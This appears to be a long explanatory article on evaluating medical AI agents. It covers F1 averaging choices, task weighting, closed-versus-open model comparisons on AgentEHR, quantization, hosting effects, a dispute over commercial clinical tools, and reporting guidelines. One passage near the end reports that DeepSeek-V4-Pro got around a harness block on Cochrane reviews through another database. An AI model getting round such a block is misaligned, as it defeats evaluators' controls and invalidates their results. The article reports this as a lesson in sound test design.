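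The reversal occurs because micro F1 weights patients unequally. It is an average of the F1ᵢ values, with each patient weighted by the denominator of F1ᵢ, which is the number of labels the agent named plus the number of correct labels. Patients A and B have weights of 2 and 12 for system X, and 2 and 20 for system Y. The weights differ between the systems because they depend partly on how many labels each system named, so an agent that names many labels for one patient gives that patient more weight in its own score.

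Y also has the higher macro F1 here. If the eleven correct diagnoses are all different, X gets three of them right and scores 3/11, or 0.27, while Y gets nine right and scores 9/11, or 0.82. This calculation averages only over labels that are correct for some patient, so Y's two wrong diagnoses do not lower its score if they are not among these labels. Including them would lower it to 9/13, or 0.69.

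A doctor who sees one patient at a time has reason to prefer sample-wise F1, because patient A matters as much as patient B. A coding department that has to correct every wrong or missing code would look at micro F1, since it would have to make eight corrections with X and at most four with Y.

### How much a short list counts

Lists in medical benchmarks vary in length as much as in this example. Liao and colleagues publish the average number of correct labels for each of AgentEHR's tasks. The shares below follow from their figures for common conditions:

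| Task | Questions | Correct labels per question | Share of all questions | Share of all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 589 | 30.26 | 18% | 54% |
| Diagnoses | 528 | 12.03 | 16% | 19% |
| Prescriptions | 515 | 7.65 | 16% | 12% |
| Microbiology tests | 549 | 5.59 | 17% | 9% |
| Procedures | 529 | 2.46 | 16% | 4% |
| Transfers | 538 | 1.00 | 17% | 2% |

Under sample-wise F1, predicting the one unit a patient moves to counts as much as predicting 30 laboratory tests. Naming the right unit raises the F1 of a transfer question from 0 to 1. If an agent has found 15 of 30 laboratory tests and made no wrong predictions, finding another raises its F1 only from 0.67 to 0.70. If predictions were pooled across patients before computing F1, laboratory tests would dominate the score.

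This is enough to change the ranking of real models. The table below shows each model's average task score with equal weights and with weights proportional to each task's number of correct labels. The top two rows use scores from Liao and colleagues' plain loop, and the bottom two use scores on the AgentEHR questions that Wu and colleagues used. ClinSeek-35B-A3B is the small Qwen model that Wu and colleagues trained on ClinSeekAgent runs.

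| Model | Tasks weighted equally | Tasks weighted by correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.0 | 23.9 |
| ClinSeek-35B-A3B | 35.6 | 39.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.6 | 41.4 |

The order reverses in both pairs. Claude Opus 5 scores higher on laboratory tests and diagnoses, which have the longest lists, while ClinSeek-35B-A3B scores higher on microbiology tests, procedures and transfers. Its largest lead is on procedures, at 41.3 to 20.5. The weighted figures only approximate the effect of pooling, since a true micro F1 also depends on the length of each agent's answers. The weights for the second pair also rest on the assumption that the lists in Wu and colleagues' 500 questions have the same average length as those in the larger set.

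### Single answers, empty lists and guesses

A question with a single correct label can produce an F1 between 0 and 1 if the agent names several labels. For example, if it names two transfer units and one is right, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

This makes hedging worthwhile. Suppose an agent assigns one unit a 40% chance of being right and another 30%. Naming only the likelier one gives an expected F1 of 0.40, but naming both gives 0.67 × 0.70, or 0.47. More generally, adding a label raises a list's expected F1 if the label's chance of being correct is more than half the current value. At an expected F1 of 0.4, adding any diagnosis with more than a 20% chance of being correct raises the score, including many that are probably wrong.

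A long list of guesses can therefore score better than a short, cautious one. On the AgentEHR questions, ClinSeek-35B-A3B has an average recall of 53.3% and an average precision of 32.4%. On average, it found about half of the correct labels for a question, and about two thirds of the labels it gave were wrong.

Empty lists need a rule of their own. If both the agent's list and the correct list are empty, the formula divides zero by zero, although the agent is right. Suppose 24 questions in a set of 100 have an empty correct answer, about the same share as in FHIR-AgentBench. An agent correctly answers "none" to all 24 and averages 0.50 on the other 76. Its sample-wise F1 depends on the rule:

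| Rule when both lists are empty | Sample-wise F1 |
|---|---|
| Score of 1 | 0.62 |
| Question left out | 0.50 |
| Score of 0 | 0.38 |

When a task includes patients with nothing to find, it is sensible to score a correct empty answer as 1, because a score of 0 would penalize the agent for being right.

Micro F1 avoids the division by zero, but it gives no credit for a correct empty answer. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, tested agents that look for faults in sound recordings, and half of their 50 recordings had none. They pooled the counts over the whole batch, so each fault has the same weight. Correctly calling a recording clean then adds nothing to the score, while a false alarm adds a false positive. To score whether agents could tell if a recording was faulty, they used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the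 accuracy on faulty recordings and the accuracy on clean ones.

### Averaging over tasks or over questions

Benchmarks with several tasks also need a rule for combining scores across tasks. Liao and colleagues compute an F1 for each task and average the six results, so each task counts equally. Wu and colleagues average over all questions, so tasks with more questions count for more. The two methods give the same result when every task has the same number of questions, as in Wu and colleagues' AgentEHR test, which has 100 questions for each of five tasks.

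When tasks have different numbers of questions, averaging over questions can rank agents differently from averaging over tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 900 yes-or-no questions and 100 questions that ask for a list of diagnoses. Agent A scores 80 on the yes-or-no questions and 30 on the lists, and agent B scores 78 and 45. Agent A leads by 75.0 to 74.7 in the average over questions, but agent B leads by 61.5 to 55.0 in the average over the two tasks.

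ClinSeek-Bench-Text is a milder case, with 720 yes-or-no questions about risk and 1,080 others, most of which ask for lists. Kimi K2.6 scored 79.6 on the risk questions and 30.1 on the rest, for an overall score of 49.9. Almost two thirds of that total comes from the risk questions, although they make up 40% of the set. The 30.1 is therefore a much better guide than the 49.9 to whether an agent can work out a list of diagnoses.

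The size of a gain also depends on how the scores are averaged. On Wu and colleagues' image questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher as an agent than when it was given evidence selected in advance. If the six tasks had equal weight, the gain would be 6.6 points. The difference comes mainly from the smallest task, which asks for all the conditions of a patient in intensive care. This task has only 120 of the 989 questions, but the model gained 29.6 points on it.

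Giving each category equal weight would probably shrink Claude Opus 5's gain on the text questions, because its largest losses, of 8 to 9 points, are in the three smallest of the 13 text and 6 image categories. Reporting a separate score for each task avoids the weighting problem, but each score is based on fewer questions and so has a wider error bar.

### Two formulas called macro F1

Even the name of an average does not always identify the calculation. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the same name:

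- Averaged F1: compute F1 for each label, then average the results.
- F1 of averages: average precision over the labels, average recall over the labels, and put the two averages into the F1 formula.

The F1 of averages is provably never lower than the averaged F1 and can exceed it by up to 0.5. In an extreme example, a program sorts 10,200 items into two classes and gets only 100 in each class right. It makes 10,000 errors, all of them items of one class assigned to the other. One class has a precision of about 0.01 and a recall of 1, and the other has the reverse. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the averaged F1 is also 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.505, so the F1 of averages is 0.505. When the errors are split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 0.02.

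The two formulas can also rank programs differently. In another of Opitz and Burst's examples, a bias towards one class raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the averaged F1, because a program should not score higher for having lopsided errors.

Medical coding papers compute macro F1 in two ways. *Effective Medical Code Prediction via Label Internal Alignment* (2023) averages the F1 scores of the labels, while *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) computes F1 from mean precision and mean recall. A table that copied the macro F1 from each paper would compare two different quantities.

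The same gap appears in averages over questions. ClinSeek-35B-A3B's average precision of 32.4 and average recall of 53.3 would give an F1 of 40.3, but its sample-wise F1 is 35.6. Readers who recompute F1 from the published precision and recall will therefore often get a higher number than the published F1, even if the published scores are correct.

### A replication that doubled the scores

In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reran the leading medical coding models under identical conditions. Several had looked worse than they were because of weak configurations, poor splits between training and test data, and insufficient evaluation. Earlier work had also calculated macro F1 in a "sub-optimal" way, and correcting the calculation doubled the macro F1 scores.

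Codes that never occur in the test data can cause an error of about this size. *Medical code prediction with multi-view convolution and description-regularized label-dependent attention* (2018) reports that this was true of 54% of the codes in its full code set. Recall for these codes is zero divided by zero. If a program counts their F1 as 0 in the average, even a perfect model scores only 0.46. Leaving them out multiplies every model's score by 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The 2018 paper avoided the problem by reporting macro F1 only for the 50 most common codes, and *Entity Anchored ICD Coding* averages over the codes that appear in the test set.

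A correction that multiplies every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. The correction matters when someone compares a new model's corrected score with an old model's uncorrected one, because the new model would seem twice as good even if both performed equally well.

The choice between micro and macro F1 did change the order of models in the replication. HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*, a leaderboard page, lists these results from Edin and colleagues for hospital stays coded in ICD-10, the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases:

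| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 58.5 | 21.1 |
| LAAT | 57.9 | 20.3 |
| MultiResCNN | 56.9 | 21.1 |

LAAT beats MultiResCNN by a point on micro F1 but trails it by 0.8 points on macro F1. These gaps are small, but the ranking also changes between micro and macro F1 on stays coded in the older ICD-9, according to HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9*. This makes chance a less likely explanation.

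Macro F1 is so much lower because it gives rare codes the same weight as common ones, and Edin and colleagues found that all the models struggled with rare codes. *Code Like Humans* (2025) summarizes their analysis as showing that a code's F1 rises with its frequency until the code has about 100 training examples, then levels off. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) uses micro F1 as its main measure and adds macro F1 to reflect performance across individual codes.

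Macro F1 is hard to use on the much smaller benchmarks for medical agents. Wu and colleagues' 100 diagnosis questions contain roughly 1,200 correct labels, if their lists are of average length for AgentEHR. That is an average of about four labels for each of the 283 categories, and many categories would have one or none. A single answer could then change a category's F1 from 0 to 1. Sample-wise and micro F1 are better for benchmarks of this size because they don't depend on having enough examples of each label.

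### Errors that F1 treats as equal

Suppose a patient has ten diagnoses, including sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a mild vitamin D deficiency. One agent names everything except the sepsis, and another names everything except the vitamin D deficiency. Both have an F1 of 18/19, or about 0.95, even though the patient could die from the first error and would probably never notice the second.

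No choice of average accounts for how dangerous it is to miss a particular diagnosis. Macro F1 gives rare labels more weight, but a rare condition can be harmless, and sepsis is common in intensive care. One remedy is to weight each label by its danger. If sepsis has a weight of 10 and the other nine diagnoses have a weight of 1, an agent that misses only the sepsis has a weighted recall of 9/19, or 0.47, while an agent that misses only one of the others has 18/19, or 0.95. Doctors would have to agree on the weights before the test, and they might not. A simpler option is to report recall separately for a short list of diagnoses that an agent must not miss.

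F1 also treats precision and recall symmetrically. An agent with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9 has the same F1, 0.72, as one with the two values exchanged. But *Deep Label-Wise Attentive Temporal Convolutional Networks Improve Medical Coding* (2026) argues that recall matters more in a hospital, because searching a patient's documents for a missing code can cost much more than deleting a wrong one from a list. The measure F2 takes this view into account by giving recall more weight:

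F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

It gives 0.82 to the agent with the higher recall and 0.64 to the other. For agents that prescribe drugs, false positives can be just as dangerous as false negatives, so the right balance between precision and recall depends on the task.

Near misses count as complete errors too. An agent that names the wrong type of diabetes gets no more credit than one that names a broken leg, unless the benchmark puts both types of diabetes in the same category. Human coders often differ in such details. In *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023), two people independently coded diagnoses from hospital letters using SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that links related terms. They chose exactly the same code in 73% of cases, and codes at most two links apart in 90%. *A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022)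 describes measures that use such links to distinguish related codes from unrelated ones. AgentEHR reduces the problem by grouping about 110,000 diagnosis codes into 283 categories.

The list of correct answers can be incomplete. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) compared the codes in MIMIC-III with the discharge summaries and found that up to 35% of the occurrences of the most common codes were missing. If a patient has ten conditions and the coders recorded seven, an agent that names all ten has a precision of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.82, while one that names only the recorded seven has an F1 of 1. Part of AgentEHR draws on MIMIC-III, so a lower score there can mean that an agent read the notes more thoroughly than the coders did. Testers can check for this by having doctors review a sample of the false positives.

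## Comparing closed and open models

Wu and colleagues report that their small open model, ClinSeek-35B-A3B, scored higher on AgentEHR than Claude Opus 5, a closed model. The order of the two models reversed when the F1 averaging changed. Both ran in the same harness on the same questions, but they differed in training and in several settings.

### The scores

Each model answered the 500 questions once. These are the average F1 scores in percent, from the 2026 revision of the paper:

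| Model | Type | Average | Procedures | Diagnoses | Laboratory tests | Microbiology | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 38.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 31.1 | 27.3 |
| ClinSeek-35B-A3B | Open, trained for the task | 35.6 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 33.8 | 37.9 | 43.7 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 33.2 | 28.7 | 51.1 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 18.6 |
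| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 31.9 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 36.8 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 31.6 | 20.5 | 48.0 | 44.5 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open | 28.1 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 30.9 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 27.7 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 22.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 25.9 | 24.6 | 42.8 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.9 | 24.0 | 43.8 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
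| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 24.4 | 23.8 | 32.6 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Open | 23.7 | 24.9 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 23.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 19.5 | 17.9 | 28.4 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 15.1 |

Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, have since appeared, so this is a ranking of an earlier generation.

ClinSeek-35B-A3B beats four of the five closed models. But the seven open models without special training all score below every closed model. The model in the last row is the one Wu and colleagues trained to make ClinSeek-35B-A3B, so the training accounts for the difference between last place and second.

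The lead over Claude Opus 5 comes entirely from procedures. On the other four tasks, Opus 5 averages 34.4 and ClinSeek-35B-A3B averages 34.2.

### Practice on the benchmark's training questions

AgentEHR has separate training and test questions. Wu and colleagues collected training data by running GPT-5.6 Sol on 3,000 of the training questions. They then trained the small Qwen model to reproduce the reasoning, tool calls and answers in 2,628 of those runs.

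No test question was in the training data, so the model could not have memorized the answers. But it had practised the same tasks with the same tools, the same lists of permitted answers and records from the same hospital. None of the other models had this practice in the experiment.

The training changed how the model searched. After training, it read imaging reports or discharge notes on 74% of the test questions, up from 12%. It also made an average of 15.7 calls to read patient data before first looking up a permitted answer, up from 4.4. These habits could also help with other records, but Wu and colleagues tested the trained model only on AgentEHR.

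A closed model can also learn from training questions, even if nobody outside the company can change its weights. Liao and colleagues tested this with an extended version of RetroSum, their method of summarizing an agent's history. The agent attempts training questions, compares its answers with the correct ones and writes down lessons. The harness then adds those lessons to the prompt for similar patients. This raised average F1 from 26.1 to 28.8 for Grok-4.1-fast and from 24.3 to 26.1 for GPT-5-mini.

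A gain of that size would close roughly half to two thirds of the four-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and ClinSeek-35B-A3B. This is only a rough estimate because the two papers use different harnesses and filters. A direct test would be to run Opus 5 with lessons from the same 3,000 questions.

Much of the trained model's score also comes from learning from a closed model. Wu and colleagues report on their project page that in the first version, from May 2026, the student reached 94.4% of the score of its teacher, Claude Opus 4.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the teacher, the student reached 92%. These results are useful to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, but they are weak evidence that open models don't need closed ones.

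### Unequal reasoning budgets

At high effort, GPT-5.6 could in principle use almost all of its 8,192-token output limit for reasoning, nearly twice the 4,096-token reasoning budget that Wu and colleagues list for Claude models. Claude Opus 5 probably did not run with that budget, as explained in the section on temperature.

Testers cannot exactly equalize these settings. The same number of tokens can support different amounts of reasoning, because one model may write out every step and another may use short notes. Effort levels are not equivalent either, because each company decides what "high" means for its own models. Testers can run each model at several levels and plot its score against the tokens used or the cost. If Opus 5 scored below ClinSeek-35B-A3B at every level, its reasoning budget could not explain the gap.

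Other results suggest that the budget isn't the whole explanation. With the same listed settings, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.6 and 6.3 points on the two ClinSeek-Bench sets but trailed it by 7.2 points on AgentEHR. Opus 5 also clearly beat the older Claude Opus 4.6 on both ClinSeek-Bench sets but trailed it by 1.6 points on AgentEHR. Something about AgentEHR, especially its procedure questions, seems to suit Opus 5 badly, but the published scores don't show what it is.

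### The output limit and the extra round

When GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 used up the output limit on reasoning, Wu and colleagues gave them an extra round in which they could answer but not search.

There is a good case for the extra round, because without it these questions would have scored zero and the average would have depended heavily on an output limit unrelated to medicine. The models received no new evidence in that round, so it could not make up for a poor search. Claude models with a working budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens would always have had thousands of tokens left for an answer, whereas GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 had no such reserve.

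The main objection is that the rule applies to two named models instead of to any model that runs out of tokens. If MiniMax M2.7 or a Claude model ran out, it did not get an extra round. The extra round also gives the two models more output than the limit allows the others, and it hides a fault that a hospital using these settings would encounter.

The effect could be large enough to change the order of the open models. Suppose GLM-5.2 needed the extra round on 20% of the questions and averaged an F1 of 25 on them. The round would then account for 5 of its 24.9 points. Without it, GLM-5.2 would score 19.9, almost the same as the untrained small Qwen model. Wu and colleagues say only that the two models ran out "frequently", so readers can't calculate the real effect.

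On balance, giving a model the extra round is better than scoring it zero, provided that every model gets the round under the same condition. Testers should also publish the number of questions affected and the score without the extra round. Raising the output limit for all models would be better still, because a model that runs out of tokens in the middle of a search may not yet have the evidence it needs.

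The extra round doesn't explain ClinSeek-35B-A3B's lead over Claude Opus 5, since neither model received it. However, a higher round limit might have raised the scores of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, which matters for the claim that ClinSeek-35B-A3B beats all the other open models. They would have needed about 10 more points to catch up.

### The missing interval

Wu and colleagues report that the trained model gained 16.1 points over its starting point, with a 95% interval of 14.0 to 18.3. They give no interval for the gaps between the trained model and the closed models.

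The published interval allows a rough estimate. It extends about 2.2 points to either side, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.1 points. If the score differences between ClinSeek-35B-A3B and each closed model vary about as much from question to question, the intervals would be:

| Compared with | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.2 | −5.4 to −1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.8 | −0.4 to +4.0 |
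| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.4 | +0.2 to +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.7 | +1.5 to +5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.0 | +1.8 to +6.2 |

The lead over Claude Opus 5 is therefore probably not due to chance, while the lead over GPT-5.6 Luna could be. A second model trained the same way with another random seed might score somewhat higher or lower, and these intervals don't cover that variation. Wu and colleagues plan to release the raw outputs of all their runs, which would let others calculate the real intervals.

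After training on a stronger closed model's runs, a small open model scored higher on average than Claude Opus 5 in the harness and on the kinds of questions used for that training. This result doesn't show that the open model would score higher on other medical work, or that it would still score higher if Opus 5 had the same training and a different reasoning budget.

### Closed models that change or disappear

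Even with equal settings, a test of a closed model is harder to repeat because the model's owner can update or withdraw it. Wu and colleagues warn that the versions behind the services they used may change, which is one reason they plan to release the raw outputs. Others could then recompute every score after a model is withdrawn, but they couldn't test how it would have answered with a larger reasoning budget.

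Closed models also usually show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it. To obtain reasoning for their training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write down its thoughts with a separate tool before each action. These notes may differ from the reasoning that produced the action. When an open model fails, testers can often read its full reasoning and see where it went wrong.

Anyone who keeps a copy of an open model's weights can run it again years later. But an open model's name does not fully determine its behaviour either, because people run the same weights in different ways.

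### Compressed weights

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The compressed weights are approximations, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. For a model with 235 billion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory needed from 470 gigabytes to about 118.

Liao and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B-A22B compressed to 4 bits. In the plain loop, it averaged an F1 of 15.4, below the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B (15.9) and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (18.0), neither of which they list as compressed. This could mean that larger Qwen models are no better at this work, or that compression hurt the largest one. The experiment can't show which, because it didn't include the large model at full precision.

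The order changes with the version of RetroSum that uses lessons from training questions. The compressed model scores highest at 24.5, followed by the 80-billion-parameter model at 24.3 and the smallest model at 21.2. Compression therefore did not make the large model useless, though it may still have lowered its score.

In their study of how agents use scientific models, Wiedmann and colleagues ran all three sizes of Qwen at 8 bits because they lacked the hardware for higher precision. Using the same precision makes the comparison between sizes fairer. But if compression lowers an open model's score by a few points, the model will compare worse with a closed model because of the tester's hardware.

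### The same model on different hosts

Many testers rent access to open models from hosting companies. These companies choose the precision, software and context window, which can affect scores.

*Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that run GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. This is a gap of 9.5 points, but the caption of the same table gives it as 12.5. *Token Arena* attributes the gap to some hosts selling a faster version with 8-bit weights.

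Part of this gap may be due to chance. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and the highest and lowest of 19 scores will be far apart even if the services are identical. A standard deviation of 2.6 points would produce an average gap of 9.5 points between the highest and lowest scores. The result is a reason to check the host, but it doesn't mean two randomly chosen hosts differ by nearly 10 points.

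Speed varied much more across hosts, from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second. If a harness limits time, an agent might finish on a fast host but not on a slow one.

Even on the same host, the software that runs a model can also affect its score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the program Ollama than with the reference software. The models still kept their reference order in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, because most of them were far enough apart that a shift of a few points did not change their order. In many settings, the scores changed less than the individual answers did, because new errors partly offset new correct answers.

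The ranking is less certain when scores are close. Four of the open models in the AgentEHR table, from Kimi K2.6 to Nemotron 3 Super, are within 2.2 points of each other. Wu and colleagues reached all four through a gateway and don't name the hosts, so differences between hosts could account for part of their order. The comparison between ClinSeek-35B-A3B and its untrained version is much better controlled, because they ran both on their own machines with identical settings.

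Some differences between hosts can affect agents but don't show up on mathematics problems. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts offering a similar number of models can differ in the variants, context windows and protocols they support. An agent that finishes a task on one host could run out of context on another. Price is a poor guide to these differences, since most hosts charge within 5% of the official price.

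The format of tool calls can also differ. An open model writes a tool call as text in a format it learned in training, and the host's software has to convert this text into a request. If the software is built for a slightly different format, the call fails even when the model has chosen the right tool. The scores from *Token Arena* and *The Silent Hyperparameter* described here are for mathematics, so they don't show how much a medical agent's score would change between hosts. Testers can find out by running some of their questions on a second host.

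### Questions selected with one group of models

The choice of questions can also favour closed models. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,553 unsolved biomedical research questions. Agents search the scientific literature and databases for up to ten rounds, and their answers are graded with a checklist for each question, which covers whether the answer deals properly with the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.

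Jeong selected the hardest questions by keeping only those that three open models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, all failed. Related open models not used in the selection solved about 17% of these questions. Three closed models, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, solved between 29% and 60%.

Some of this gap would appear even if the two groups were equally good. Suppose two models each solve half of a large set of questions, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model fails, the first model scores 0% on them and the second still scores 50%. Related models tend to fail on similar questions, so selecting questions based on three open models also lowers the scores of other models related to them.

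The gap of 12 to 43 points is not a fair measure of how much better the closed models are at this task, though they may well be better. A fair comparison would require both groups to answer all the questions, or a random sample of them. The selection does serve Jeong's aim of finding questions that are hard for open models.

### Patient data and outside services

Privacy rules also affect which models researchers can compare. MIMIC's data use agreement forbids researchers from sharing the records. An agent that uses a closed model, or an open model on a rented service, sends parts of a record to the provider in every round, so researchers have to make sure that the agreement allows this and that the provider handles the data as it requires. Wu and colleagues sent requests for most of their models through a gateway, and their list of settings does not include the data-handling terms.

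A team can comply with patient privacy rules by running an open model on its own computers, so that no patient data goes to an outside company. It may then have to compress the model to fit that hardware, while the closed model runs on its owner's hardware at whatever precision the owner has chosen. Complying with the privacy rules can therefore make the comparison less equal.

It also limits what researchers can publish. Since Wu and colleagues can't redistribute MIMIC, they plan to release question identifiers and programs that rebuild their benchmark from the original data. A complete run log contains search results from patient records, so researchers can't simply post it on a public website either.

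### Commercial clinical products

Products for doctors are even harder to compare, because outsiders often can't see which model they use, what instructions it receives or how many searches it makes. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models. All the models compared are closed, so the study contrasts general models with specialized products rather than closed models with open ones.

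Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes the study and the dispute that followed. The general models scored higher in all three parts:

- MedQA, which consists of medical examination questions
- HealthBench, which scores longer answers about health
- 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, added after reviewers had criticized the first two parts

In the third part, three physicians from a group of 12 judged each answer without knowing which system had written it. Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, found this blinded review the most convincing evidence. Ghassemi pointed out that an overall judgement favours fluent, conversational answers, which general models are good at producing.

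OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Its main scientific objection was that general models may have seen the benchmark questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Kucharski also discusses this argument in *Benchmark bickering*. The objection is serious for the MedQA and HealthBench results but applies less to the 100 new questions. UpToDate objected that this sample of new questions was small and that others could not reproduce it, since the team had published only examples.

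One of the journal's reviewers had raised similar doubts about the first version. According to the *Peer Review File*, the reviewer thought the basic observation might be right but that "fundamental flaws" in the design undermined the conclusions.

Both sides had interests in the outcome. OpenEvidence said the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that it had refused. The researchers replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but Spichak notes that the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who judged the answers.

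The study compares what a doctor would have got from each product at the time of testing, which helps someone choosing between them, but it can't show why one did better. A product might score lower because of its model, its search or an instruction to keep answers short, and its maker can change any of these without telling users.

The products tested in the study are already out of date. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported on 8 September that OpenEvidence had released three new models to clinicians. The company also announced that its model Darwin had scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark whose use it had criticized that summer.

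A product's maker may also not let testers run it in their own harness. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested whether agents could reach the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of medical studies. Their harness blocked access to the reviews so that agents had to work from the underlying evidence. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the block by requesting a review through another database with an identifier it had memorized, and the team had to block that route too.

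The best agent in this harness had an F1 of 0.337. OpenEvidence and other public products scored between 0.361 and 0.522, but they had access to the reviews. Blocking the reviews lowered the other agents' scores by 0.020 to 0.172. The products' higher scores are therefore not evidence that they are better at drawing conclusions from medical studies.

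## What a report of such a comparison should state

Jung and colleagues disclosed which systems could open the reviews in the Cochrane test, so readers can discount the commercial products' higher scores. Readers can't allow for a round limit or a dropped temperature setting unless the testers report it. Several reporting guidelines cover what medical researchers should disclose about a language model, but the two most detailed ones described here have no items on tool calls or rounds.

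### Guidelines for medical studies

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the facts a paper should contain. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, drew up a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Authors who test an existing model should report, among other things:

- the model's name, version and last date of training
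- the settings used to generate text, such as temperature and maximum length
- the date on which they queried a closed model
- the evaluation metrics
- the computing used, or a substitute such as cost or running time
- whether the data and code are available

The item on generating text mentions the consistency of outputs, but no item requires authors to state how many times they asked each question.

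MI-CLEAR-LLM is shorter and covers repeated runs better. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists eight categories, including randomness. Authors should report the temperature, the number of attempts and the agreement between them. They should also say how they combined the attempts, such as by averaging or by counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, so that readers can tell a pass@1 score from a pass@3 score.

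For closed models, Park and colleagues also want the date of each query, because a name such as "gpt-4o" could refer to any of three dated versions. For open models that researchers run themselves, they want the source of the weights, any changes to them, the exact release and the type of graphics card.

In February 2026, Mese, Akinci and Kocak published REFINE, a newer guideline for medical studies of language models and other foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks). STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy with any kind of AI. According to a comparison of checklists in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, STARD-AI doesn't cover prompt design. None of these guidelines is specific to agents.

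Published studies often omit basic details. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviews eight studies, of which two reported model parameters, one cited a guideline for language models, and none printed its full prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies of kidney medicine often left out details of the model setup and rarely shared code.

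In *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, Suh, Jeong and colleagues checked 246 radiology papers against MI-CLEAR-LLM and TRIPOD-LLM and found the reporting insufficient. All 246 papers appeared before TRIPOD-LLM was published in a journal in January 2025, so the review can't show whether that guideline has since improved reporting.

### The Harness Card

For agent tests, Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a disclosure form called a Harness Card. It has 43 fields in seven groups, which cover limits, tools, context, retries, logs, checks on the agent's output, and permissions. The card for their own full harness lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step and 32,000 tokens of context. It also records that the harness summarizes old steps, tries a failed call up to three times and can go back up to three saved states.

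Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks on a short version of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34% in another, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the public collection that Hardy and colleagues analysed. A table that gave only the model's name would omit the reason for this difference.

The card leaves out the model's own settings. In their own experiment, Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran every model with its provider's default settings. They list an output limit and a timeout for each model, but no temperature or reasoning effort.

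The table shows how far three of these checklists cover the settings discussed in the earlier sections:

| Setting | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per question | Partly: consistency of outputs | Yes | No |
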